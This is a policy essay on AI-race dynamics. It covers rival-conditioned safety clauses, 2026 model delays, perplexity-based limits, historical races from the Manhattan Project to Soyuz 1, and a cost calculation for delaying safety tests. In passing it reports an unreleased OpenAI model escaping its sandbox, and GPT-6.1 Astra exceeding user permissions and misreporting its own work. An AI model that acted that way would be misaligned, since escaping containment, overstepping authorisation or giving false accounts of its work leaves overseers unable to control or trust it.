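Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. But it requires better evidence than most arguments about rivals do, because the rival must already have released the system. Managers could not use the clause merely because they believe a rival is two months from a release. OpenAI also has to establish how dangerous the system is and how well protected, both of which outsiders can test, but it doesn't have to guess what the rival wants.

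The clause does not define rigorous confirmation or specify who outside OpenAI would check it. Under the framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much discretion this leaves the company. In the British and American government tests, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but it was much worse at them than the best American models. A company that wanted to relax its own safeguards could stress the first finding and play down the second.

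If two companies both kept the fourth promise, they could not take turns undercutting each other, but the least careful developer would still set the minimum for everyone else. The third promise is easier to meet for misuse than for accidents, because a criminal who can already get help from one model gains little from a second, while a model that escapes its developer's control adds a separate danger.

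Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 set a looser condition. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, or was about to, so Anthropic could act on a forecast. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards were not ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that commitments by one company made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its decision to delay would therefore depend partly on its estimate of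 its lead over competitors.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. The company's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, but the document sets no test for deciding whether they have.

The law now limits what such clauses can permit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, and notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond them. A rival's behaviour could justify loosening only the commitments that exceed those requirements.

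### Who waited in 2026

The claim that nobody else will wait is a forecast, and events in 2026 tested it several times. The scores below come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark scale described earlier.

| Held back | What followed at the closest American rival | Visible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro has the top public score the next day; Anthropic is back on top by July |
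| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November | Anthropic takes the record by 5 points; OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties it by 17 November |
| Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks, from November | OpenAI proposes limits for all developers on 30 November | About 1.6 points at the usual rate of progress |

Rivals therefore did keep releasing models while one company held back, but none of them gained a lasting lead. Anthropic regained first place after the Mythos decision with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June and which scored less than a point above GPT-5.5 Pro. The six-week estimate comes from Epoch AI's usual 14 points a year:

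14 × 6 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.6 points.

Epoch AI's uncertainty range for one model, Kimi K3, was 5 points wide, so a delay of that length might not show up in the scores. These figures exclude lost sales, for which neither company has published an estimate.

The companies did not say that a rival's pause had changed their plans. Ding concedes that the public record does not show whether the Mythos announcement affected OpenAI's plans. Amodei attributes Anthropic's autumn delay to the company's own standards, chiefly the need to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). He says no safety or security incident prompted the delay. A commenter replying to StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic made a further sacrifice by moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work.

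In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had also paused its most advanced training, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment used for testing. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September.

Experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* doubted that OpenAI would really give competitors time by pausing, and suspected it was seeking publicity. They had some reason to be sceptical, because a company gives up less by pausing when it needs its chips for other work. OpenAI was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

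The GPT-6.1 decision is also weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what its users had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. Few customers would want an assistant that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons for its decision. A better test of restraint would be a model that customers badly wanted and only the safety team opposed.

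Even so, "nobody else will wait" was false as a general claim, though it could easily have looked true to a competitor watching OpenAI's releases. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) described the company as releasing models at "breakneck speed". OpenAI says it had paused training in September, yet it launched GPT-6 Astra early that month and two more models later in the month. Those models were already trained, so their launches revealed little about what the company was doing at the time.

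Some critics think the waits were much too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He thinks the United States should pause at once, partly to show China that it was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", in part because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. They disagree about how a rival would respond to restraint, and the American companies' short delays provide little evidence about that.

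### Agreeing on limits

In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime". But on 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

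OpenAI argues that without shared rules, careful companies will fall behind. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get every leading developer to agree on an approach.

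Any such agreement needs a way to measure a rival's progress. In November OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers calculate it after pretraining, the first stage of training. They show the model text it has not seen and record the probability, p, that it gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln(p), and

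perplexity = e^loss.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own private code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of 2.7. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. At a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, models began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the next important jump in ability at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

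Pachocki acknowledges that the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands, so publishing them is a more convincing signal than calling for cooperation. But there is also contrary evidence, since Fortune (2026) reported in April that Brockman was a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies the AI industry favours.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the disclosure and offered to work on shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Each company measures loss on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. If OpenAI reported 0.75 and Anthropic 0.80, nobody could tell which had the better model, though each could see how fast the other was improving.

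Loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but on Anthropic's internal index of ability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. Kaplan warns that if developers limited only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

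In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability still rose about 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (likely range 35 to 75%). Ivanov doubts anyone can assume that closed models behave similarly, but if they do, even a complete freeze on perplexity would only about halve the speed of progress.

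A competitor who relied only on OpenAI's loss figures could have badly underestimated the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, mostly through later training. The figures improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this pattern is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz still wants every leading developer, including Google, to publish its figures.

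### What competitors can and cannot see

American companies have many sources of information about one another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anyone can buy access to a competitor's released models and test them. Journalists report what executives tell their staff, as Bloomberg did when Altman raised the idea of a coordinated pause at a September meeting. Employees of different companies also act together. Constantin counts a July appeal by 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other companies among the earlier calls for restraint.

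Most of this information concerns released models and public statements. The decision to skip tests usually depends on a rival's unreleased model, and even close competitors may know very little about such models. OpenAI's loss figures were unusual because they included one. Mowshowitz notes a further improvement between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model, but the figures don't show when OpenAI will release that model or how long the company will test it first.

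Information that passes between people at rival companies has its own problems. A former employee's knowledge soon goes out of date, and an investor with stakes in two companies may have promised both to keep their secrets. People also repeat rumours. When an engineer hears from a friend at a rival that a big release is coming "soon", managers may trust the remark more than a published test because it sounds confidential.

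Outside evaluators could reveal more without publishing everything. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and companies' safeguards, has written a report on Anthropic, but the public can read only a redacted version. According to Mowshowitz, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspects that the full version contains Anthropic's loss figures. Amodei's November essay goes further and proposes evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). They could confirm that a rival had really stopped a training run, or that it planned three months of tests, without disclosing how its models work. In September 2026, they could have told Anthropic whether OpenAI's pause was real while new OpenAI models were still arriving.

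## Safety given up in earlier races

AI companies rarely reveal why they shortened a test, but older races left archives and accident inquiries. Historians can often use these to establish what people believed about a rival, whether they were right, and whether the belief led them to accept more danger. But an accident during a race may come from inexperience or bad management. An investigator who blames the rivalry has to show that somebody accepted a danger to go faster and that a slower programme would probably have avoided the harm.

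### The German bomb

Allied officials had good reasons to fear a German atomic bomb. According to HistoryNet, German physicists had begun uranium research two years before the Americans. When Allied raids damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for reactors, the Germans quickly repaired it.

Yet Germany had no large bomb project. Its army withdrew from nuclear research in early 1942, a few months before Hitler decided against an all-out effort. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts Germany's wartime nuclear budget at about 10 million marks, half of one per cent of what the country spent on the V-2 rocket. The paper concludes that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one that failed. The historian Mark Walker thinks the scientists did try, as hard as their resources allowed, but he agrees that the German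 state never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

Some of this may have been knowable in 1942. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, reports that an informant at the Norwegian plant told the British where its heavy water was going. By that summer it went only to a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig, and the British did not tell the Americans. If the account is right, these deliveries were evidence that the work was still experimental, but they could not rule out a secret site or a method that needed no heavy water.

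The decision to go ahead in 1942 is therefore easy to defend. The Manhattan Project took about three years from its formal start in August 1942 to produce four bombs. If the United States had waited for proof of a German project, it would still have been about three years from a bomb when the proof arrived. The German bomb that the Allies feared was unlikely but possible. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had started an aggressive project by mid-1940.

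It is harder to explain why the project continued. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, an Allied scientific mission called Alsos captured German research papers in Strasbourg in November 1944, and its scientific head concluded that there was no German bomb. Preston (2017) thinks the Allies remained uncertain until shortly before Germany surrendered in May 1945. Even if Preston is right, the uncertainty ended about two months before the first atomic test.

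By then the project had enormous factories and a new use for the bomb, because the war with Japan continued. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left at the end of 1944 because Germany no longer seemed a competitor, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, who had both urged the United States to start the project, later called their involvement the greatest mistake of their lives.

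The project's commander, General Leslie Groves, worried that Germany would use forced labour and skip safety precautions to move faster. Germany's treatment of its V-2 workers, about 20,000 of whom died, suggests that it might have done so. Groves's own engineers also took some risks, often running the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, above their rated power to make plutonium faster. But the first of these reactors started only in late September 1944, and the other two in December and the following February, so most of that haste came after Alsos had found the Strasbourg papers. Two scientists at Los Alamos received fatal doses of radiation while handling a plutonium core, in August 1945 and May 1946, but the wartime race can't explain those accidents because Japan had already announced its surrender.

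Germany made the opposite mistake. German intelligence apparently never had any idea of the Manhattan Project's scale, although about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945.

### Missiles for a gap that did not exist

During the missile gap, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The Arms Control Association finds that the United States never had fewer intercontinental ballistic missiles in service than the Soviet Union in those years. In 1961 the United States had about forty and the Soviet Union had four, according to the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

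The new danger Americans accepted came from the missiles themselves. An ICBM arrives so quickly that a president who receives a warning has only minutes to decide whether to fire back, and the warning may be false. The Bulletin argues that the hurried American build-up brought this about sooner.

The false estimate explains only part of the build-up. The United States put its first ICBM into service in September 1959, after years of development that began before anyone spoke of a gap. It deployed most of its eventual force of about 1,000 after September 1961, by which time satellite photographs had shown that the gap did not exist. As with the atomic bomb, it continued the programme after correcting the estimate that had helped to justify it. Kennedy and the Air Force had both gained from the fear of Soviet missiles, and neither had much reason to reverse course.

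### Three fatal accidents

| Accident | Deaths | Date people were working towards | What the official inquiry blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet R-16 missile, 24 October 1960 | 92 on Soviet lists | 7 November, anniversary of the Russian Revolution | Control-system design and overconfident managers |
| Apollo 1, 27 January 1967 | 3 | Launch in February, and a Moon landing by the end of 1969 | A fire hazard that nobody had recognised, and poor design and workmanship |
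| Soyuz 1, 24 April 1967 | 1 | May Day | A parachute jammed in its container |

None of these inquiries named haste as the direct cause. The case for blaming haste is strong in the R-16 and Soyuz 1 accidents but much weaker in the Apollo 1 fire.

The R-16, which Americans called the SS-7, was meant to replace the first Soviet ICBM. The older missile took more than 20 hours to prepare, according to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, and was vulnerable to attack while crews fuelled it. Soviet leaders correctly believed they were behind the United States.

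They also hurried this launch because the missile's chief designer, Mikhail Yangel, and the commander of the missile forces, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, hoped to give Khrushchev a successful flight for the anniversary, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*. Yangel sent the first R-16 to the test range in September with many technical problems unsolved.

Crews fuelled the missile on 23 October. Safety rules required everyone who wasn't needed to leave, but about 150 people stayed, including Nedelin, whom the safety officers did not feel able to overrule. A faulty control panel then burst the wrong seals, so the missile could stand fuelled for only two more days. The crew had no procedure for draining it, and a drained missile would have been unusable anyway. By some accounts, when people suggested draining it, Nedelin shouted that there would be no chance for such things in a nuclear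 war.

The next day technicians ran several tests at once and switched on the missile's batteries early. When someone reset a timing switch, it opened a valve and started the second-stage engine, which burned through the full fuel tank below. About 250 people were around the missile, and Nedelin had been sitting within 20 metres of it. The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* gives other estimates of the dead, ranging from 60 to 150.

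Leonid Brezhnev, who led the inquiry, said that the guilty had already been punished. Nedelin had received at least two calls from the Kremlin that day, possibly from Khrushchev, so the commission the Kremlin sent had an obvious reason not to dwell on pressure from the leadership. It recommended resuming tests in November.

A slower programme might still have lost the missile, because the control system was badly designed. But it could have moved people away from the launch pad, and far fewer would have died. The estimate of American strength explains why the Soviet Union needed the R-16, but it doesn't explain the 7 November deadline, because a few weeks could hardly have changed the military balance. The accident delayed the first flight until February 1961.

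### Apollo 1

Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire during a launch rehearsal. Their cabin was full of pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure and contained a lot of flammable material. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove, and the crew could not open it at all once the fire had raised the pressure inside. No fire or medical teams were standing by, because nobody had classified the test as hazardous.

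The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) blames the accident on overconfidence, which came from using pure oxygen in earlier American spacecraft without a fire. Frank Borman, an astronaut who served on NASA's review board, attributed it to oversight rather than negligence or overconfidence. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* reports that a General Electric executive had warned NASA about the danger of fires on the ground four months before the accident.

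The Apollo program also showed signs of hurry. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* records that the spacecraft arrived with 113 significant engineering changes still to make, and that staff received 209 pages of revised test procedures the evening before the fire. The board found that the late revisions did not contribute to the accident. Stronger evidence came from NASA's head, James Webb. He told the Senate committee in November 1967 that some improvements to the redesigned capsule, such as the removal of combustible material, used knowledge NASA already had at the time of the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule".

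That schedule came from a goal the United States had set in 1961, when it was behind in space. By January 1967 it was ahead. The Soviet Union had flown no cosmonauts since March 1965, and in that time NASA had flown ten crewed Gemini missions. After the fire, Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy wrote that landing on the Moon in the 1970s instead "would in no way be a political or technical disaster". The full committee also put safety ahead of target dates, but it considered the 1969 date essential for managing the programme.

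NASA might have had a fire like Apollo 1's even without a Moon race. Two days after that fire, another in a pure-oxygen test chamber killed two airmen at an Air Force base in Texas, and no launch depended on that chamber. The schedule probably kept some known improvements out of Apollo 1, but the failure to recognize that a routine ground test was dangerous mattered at least as much.

NASA turned out to have time for the repairs, which delayed the first crewed Apollo flight by about a year and a half and raised the programme's estimated cost by $472 million, or 2%. American astronauts still landed on the Moon in July 1969.

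### Soyuz 1

Soviet managers knew the Americans had moved ahead, and they wanted a spectacular flight in response. They planned to launch Vladimir Komarov in one new Soyuz spacecraft and three cosmonauts in another, then have two of the three cross to Komarov's ship in orbit.

The Space Review's *Fifty years later* describes the three uncrewed test flights that came first. One spacecraft was lost during re-entry, one rocket exploded on its launch pad, and the third capsule came down in a lake with a hole in its heat shield. Most of the designers still recommended going straight to a crewed flight. On 14 April 1967, technical heads reported at least 101 anomalies in the two ships. The article quotes the diary of Nikolai Kamanin, the head of cosmonaut training, who wrote the next day that "there is no confidence". Weeks earlier, he had blamed the Apollo 1 deaths on American haste and said the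 Soviet Union was in no such hurry.

Komarov's ship developed serious faults in orbit, including a solar panel that failed to open. Managers cancelled the second launch and ordered Komarov to return. The main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve became tangled, and the capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour.

Investigators concluded that air pressure had squeezed the container and trapped the parachute. Engineers unofficially blamed a factory mistake that had left the inside of the container rough and sticky. Either way, the second Soyuz had the same defect, so its crew would probably have died too if it had flown.

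The decision to skip another test flight is the best evidence that haste caused this death. None of the earlier tests in space had revealed the fault, because no capsule had come down intact. One more uncrewed flight would probably have revealed it, though at least four drop tests had not. Three senior officials had objected to the launch at different stages, and their caution was justified even though, according to The Space Review, they never suspected the parachute.

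Vasilii Mishin, who led the design bureau, later complained of constant pressure from above but denied that it had caused any mistakes, though he had an obvious interest in denying it. The pressure came partly from the American lead, which was real, and partly from the timing of the flight. May Day was a week away, and according to Air & Space Magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight*, the flight would also coincide with a meeting of Soviet-bloc leaders in Czechoslovakia.

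### Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon

In August 1968 NASA began planning to send Apollo 8 around the Moon that December, leaving four months to prepare for the first human journey there. Borman, who commanded the flight, wrote twenty years later that Deke Slayton, the chief of the astronaut office, had told him the CIA had just learned of a Soviet plan to fly past the Moon by the end of the year.

The records from 1968 explain the change by the schedule instead. The lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon, would not be ready until March 1969. According to Apollo Explorer, George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme, thought NASA would miss its 1969 goal unless it used the next Saturn V rocket before the end of 1968. The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 3)* notes that neither Low's diary nor NASA's official records of the decision mention Soviet plans, and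 that Slayton's own memoir gives only the schedule as the reason.

The Soviet Union may still have influenced the decision. Secret intelligence would not have appeared in unclassified records, and Smithsonian Magazine's *To Boldly Go* reports that the CIA regularly briefed Webb on Soviet lunar plans. In October 1968 a senior CIA official claimed that the agency's intelligence had made the flight likely, but The Space Review's *Artemis 2, Apollo 8, and the problem with history* suggests he may have exaggerated the agency's role. The article concludes that NASA's schedule drove the decision, but NASA had such a schedule because of the Moon race.

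In April the CIA had estimated that a Soviet crew might fly around the Moon in the second half of 1968, but more probably in 1969. The forecast was reasonable. The Soviet Union did plan a crewed flight for December, but cancelled it after the uncrewed Zond 5 had guidance trouble and Zond 6 lost cabin pressure, according to Audioboom's podcast summary *The Failure of the Soviet Zond Program*. The CIA was right about Soviet intentions, but technical problems and fear of losing a crew prevented the flight.

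NASA accepted real danger with Apollo 8, because without a lunar module the crew had no second spacecraft to shelter in and only one main engine to bring them home. But NASA took the risk in stages. Webb withheld final approval until Apollo 7 had tested the spacecraft in Earth orbit in October. A NASA memo reproduced in American Spacecraft shows that controllers could still keep Apollo 8 in Earth orbit if a check failed, or send it around the Moon without entering lunar orbit. The R-16's launch crew had no such choice once they had fuelled the missile, because they could not drain it.

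## When a rival is the reason to cut safety work

NASA and its Soviet counterparts skipped specific tests to meet deadlines. The United States faces a broader version of that choice in AI policy. Many officials and companies argue that because China will not slow down, rules that slow American developers endanger the country.

### The argument in official and company statements

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes two clear examples of official US support for an AI race. In 2024 the congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

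Companies made similar arguments when the government asked for advice on that plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic also endorsed American dominance, but asked the government to build up its ability to test powerful models. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation said the country needed it to beat China. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May 2025, but it did not become law.

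President Trump repeated the argument in September 2026, a day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), Trump said the United States was ahead and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also thought winning would itself help address the risks.

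Later that month Trump met Xi Jinping. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", which he said was China's position too. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* gives a commercial reason for his reluctance. Yet the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he was more open to safeguards by November.

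### The strongest case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the argument: that AGI is possible soon, that whoever controls it alone could dominate everyone else, that it matters a great deal who that is, and that some rival is racing to build it or soon will be. If all four hold, losing the race might be irreversible.

Aschenbrenner makes this case in *Situational Awareness* by comparing AI with the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition, whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, lost 292 people, while Iraq lost tens of thousands. He expects superintelligence to fit decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. A dictator who had it might also rule indefinitely, because robotic soldiers and police would never rebel. Amodei held a milder version of this view, and *Counter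 considerations on AI arms races* quotes his phrase "robust military superiority".

Aschenbrenner also doubts that a treaty could hold. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, either side could gain that lead through a secret project, and each would fear that the other had one. Evidence that China is not racing today does not remove this problem, because its leaders could change their minds without announcing it.

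But an accident could be irreversible too. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end with both countries permanently losing control of AI. A government would then have to compare the chance of that outcome with the chance of losing permanently to its rival, and people who argue for racing usually discuss only the risk of losing to the rival.

A small lead may also be less decisive than Aschenbrenner thinks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country might need to be many generations of AI ahead to dominate a rival, and that the rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres first. Graylin points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. A small lead could grow quickly if AI began to improve itself, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that progress that fast would make it harder for anyone to stay in control.

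Their numerical argument against racing is weaker. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They then cut the payoff for a mutual race to 1, because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because domination is uncertain. If its rival doesn't race, a country now gets 3 whether it races or not. But if its rival does race, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. On these payoffs, a country does better to race if there is even a small chance that its rival will.

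Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case therefore also depends on the claim that restraint makes the rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival has a 40% chance of racing if a country holds back. Restraint would then be the better choice only if racing raised that chance above 60%. They warn readers not to put much weight on their exact numbers, and they do not say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will.

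### Whether a lead can be spent on safety

Aschenbrenner argues that racing could make AI safer. A country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it, such as by pausing for six months at a critical moment or giving much of its compute to safety research. He thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for this, while two years could be enough. Once the United States was certain to win, he would have it offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for China accepting safety rules.

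Part of this argument is sound, because in the two-team model, too, a leader could be only as careful as its lead allowed. But most measurements put the American lead in 2026 at four to eight months, which falls between his two cases. He also does not explain how a government would decide when to use that lead.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the government would use a lead for safety at all. The Trump administration, they argue, has pursued "global AI dominance" and shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. Trump's September remarks support this view, since he gave the American lead as a reason not to slow down. A government that treats both being behind and being ahead as reasons not to slow down will never use a lead for safety. American companies did pause for weeks in 2026, so developers can give up a little of their lead even if the government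 won't.

Rendall and colleagues also question the final deal. China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence, or refuse the American terms afterwards. And an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

Racing can also use up the time for safety work that a lead was supposed to provide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Many safety tests are useful only if somebody can stop a release when a model fails, and competition makes stopping harder. Safety researchers benefit from studying more capable models and can use them to help with the research, but laws and international agreements still take time to negotiate.

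Abiri thinks the lead may disappear before anyone can use it. On the Arena leaderboard, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Arena percentages are a poor measure of ability, but measurements of the lead in months also show that it is short. Abiri concludes that cutting safety rules means accepting lasting risks for a temporary benefit.

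If leads are always temporary, though, a developer has less reason to fear being overtaken, because it can catch up again. Aschenbrenner's fears make more sense if a small lead can grow until nobody can catch up. He and Abiri disagree mainly about which is true. The record so far fits Abiri's view better, because American and Chinese models have stayed close in capability, but we can't infer from it what would happen if AI did most AI research.

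Abiri also disputes that safety rules slow developers much. After the United States reformed its drug approvals and paid for more of the work with company fees, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. This shows that a well-funded regulator can reach decisions faster, but it doesn't show that the safety tests themselves can be shortened. Chinese developers also face regulatory delays. Baidu waited about six months for a government security assessment before it could release its ERNIE Bot chatbot.

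### What a three-month delay could cost

The managers in the opening example have to decide whether to allow three more months of tests. If they assume the rival is exactly level with them, waiting guarantees that it gets ahead. Suppose, as in the insurance example, that an accident would be five times as bad as losing to the rival. If being overtaken is a loss of 100, an accident is a loss of 500, and waiting is worthwhile when

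cut in accident risk × 500 > added chance of being overtaken × 100.

If the gap is zero, the added chance is 100%, so the tests would have to cut the accident risk by 20 percentage points. Few tests could do that, so the delay looks unacceptable.

Epoch AI's average gap of seven months gives a very different answer. Since that figure is uncertain, the managers could use a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on seven months with a standard deviation of three, which puts about 95% of the probability between one month and thirteen. The chance that the gap is under three months is

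Φ((3 − 7) ÷ 3) = Φ(−1.33) ≈ 9%,

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. This includes a 1% chance that the rival is already ahead. Waiting therefore adds about 8 points to the chance of being overtaken, and the tests need to cut the accident risk by only 0.08 × 100 ÷ 500, or 1.6 points.

The table varies the inputs. "SD" is the standard deviation, and the delay is three months unless the row gives another.

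| Gap in months | Rival ahead if the developer releases now | Rival ahead if it waits | Added by waiting | Cut in accident risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | Level | 100% | 100 points | 20 points |
| Average 7, SD 3 | 1% | 9% | 8 points | 1.6 points |
| Average 7, SD 5 | 8% | 21% | 13 points | 2.6 points |
| Average 7, SD 3, six-month delay | 1% | 37% | 36 points | 7.2 points |
| Average 4, SD 3 | 9% | 37% | 28 points | 5.6 points |
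| Average 2.5, SD 3 | 20% | 57% | 36 points | 7.3 points |
| Average 1, SD 2 | 31% | 84% | 53 points | 10.7 points |

In the insurance example, cutting tests added 5 percentage points to the accident risk. At that level of risk, the managers should accept a three-month delay if they expect a gap of seven months, but not if they expect four. The break-even gap is about 4.4 months, which is also what Epoch AI measured for Kimi K3 on its release day. Managers who used the long-run average gap would therefore accept the delay, while those who used the figure for the latest Chinese release could reasonably choose either option.

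Graylin and The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* both put the gap at two to three months and use this figure to argue that the American strategy of racing and restricting chips has failed. In this calculation, however, a smaller gap makes waiting riskier, so their estimate also supports the case for hurrying.

The last row is closer to the gap between leading American companies, where a developer is most likely to lose its lead by waiting. But it would lose that lead to another American company, not to China. If that is only a fifth as bad for the country, the tests need to cut the accident risk by 2.1 points instead of 10.7. A company that worries about an American competitor but cites China when it asks for weaker rules is combining the small gap between American companies with the greater harm of losing to China.

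How bad an accident would be, compared with being overtaken, matters as much as the size of the gap. With the seven-month average, the tests need to cut the accident risk by 8 percentage points to be worth running if the two outcomes are equally bad, and by 0.4 points if an accident is twenty times as bad. If being overtaken is permanent and four times as bad as an accident, the tests need to cut the risk by 33 points, and the managers should almost certainly release. This last case is Aschenbrenner's argument, and it requires a lead of weeks or months to become permanent. If that happened only one time in ten, and being overtaken otherwise did no harm, the required cut would drop to 3.3 points.

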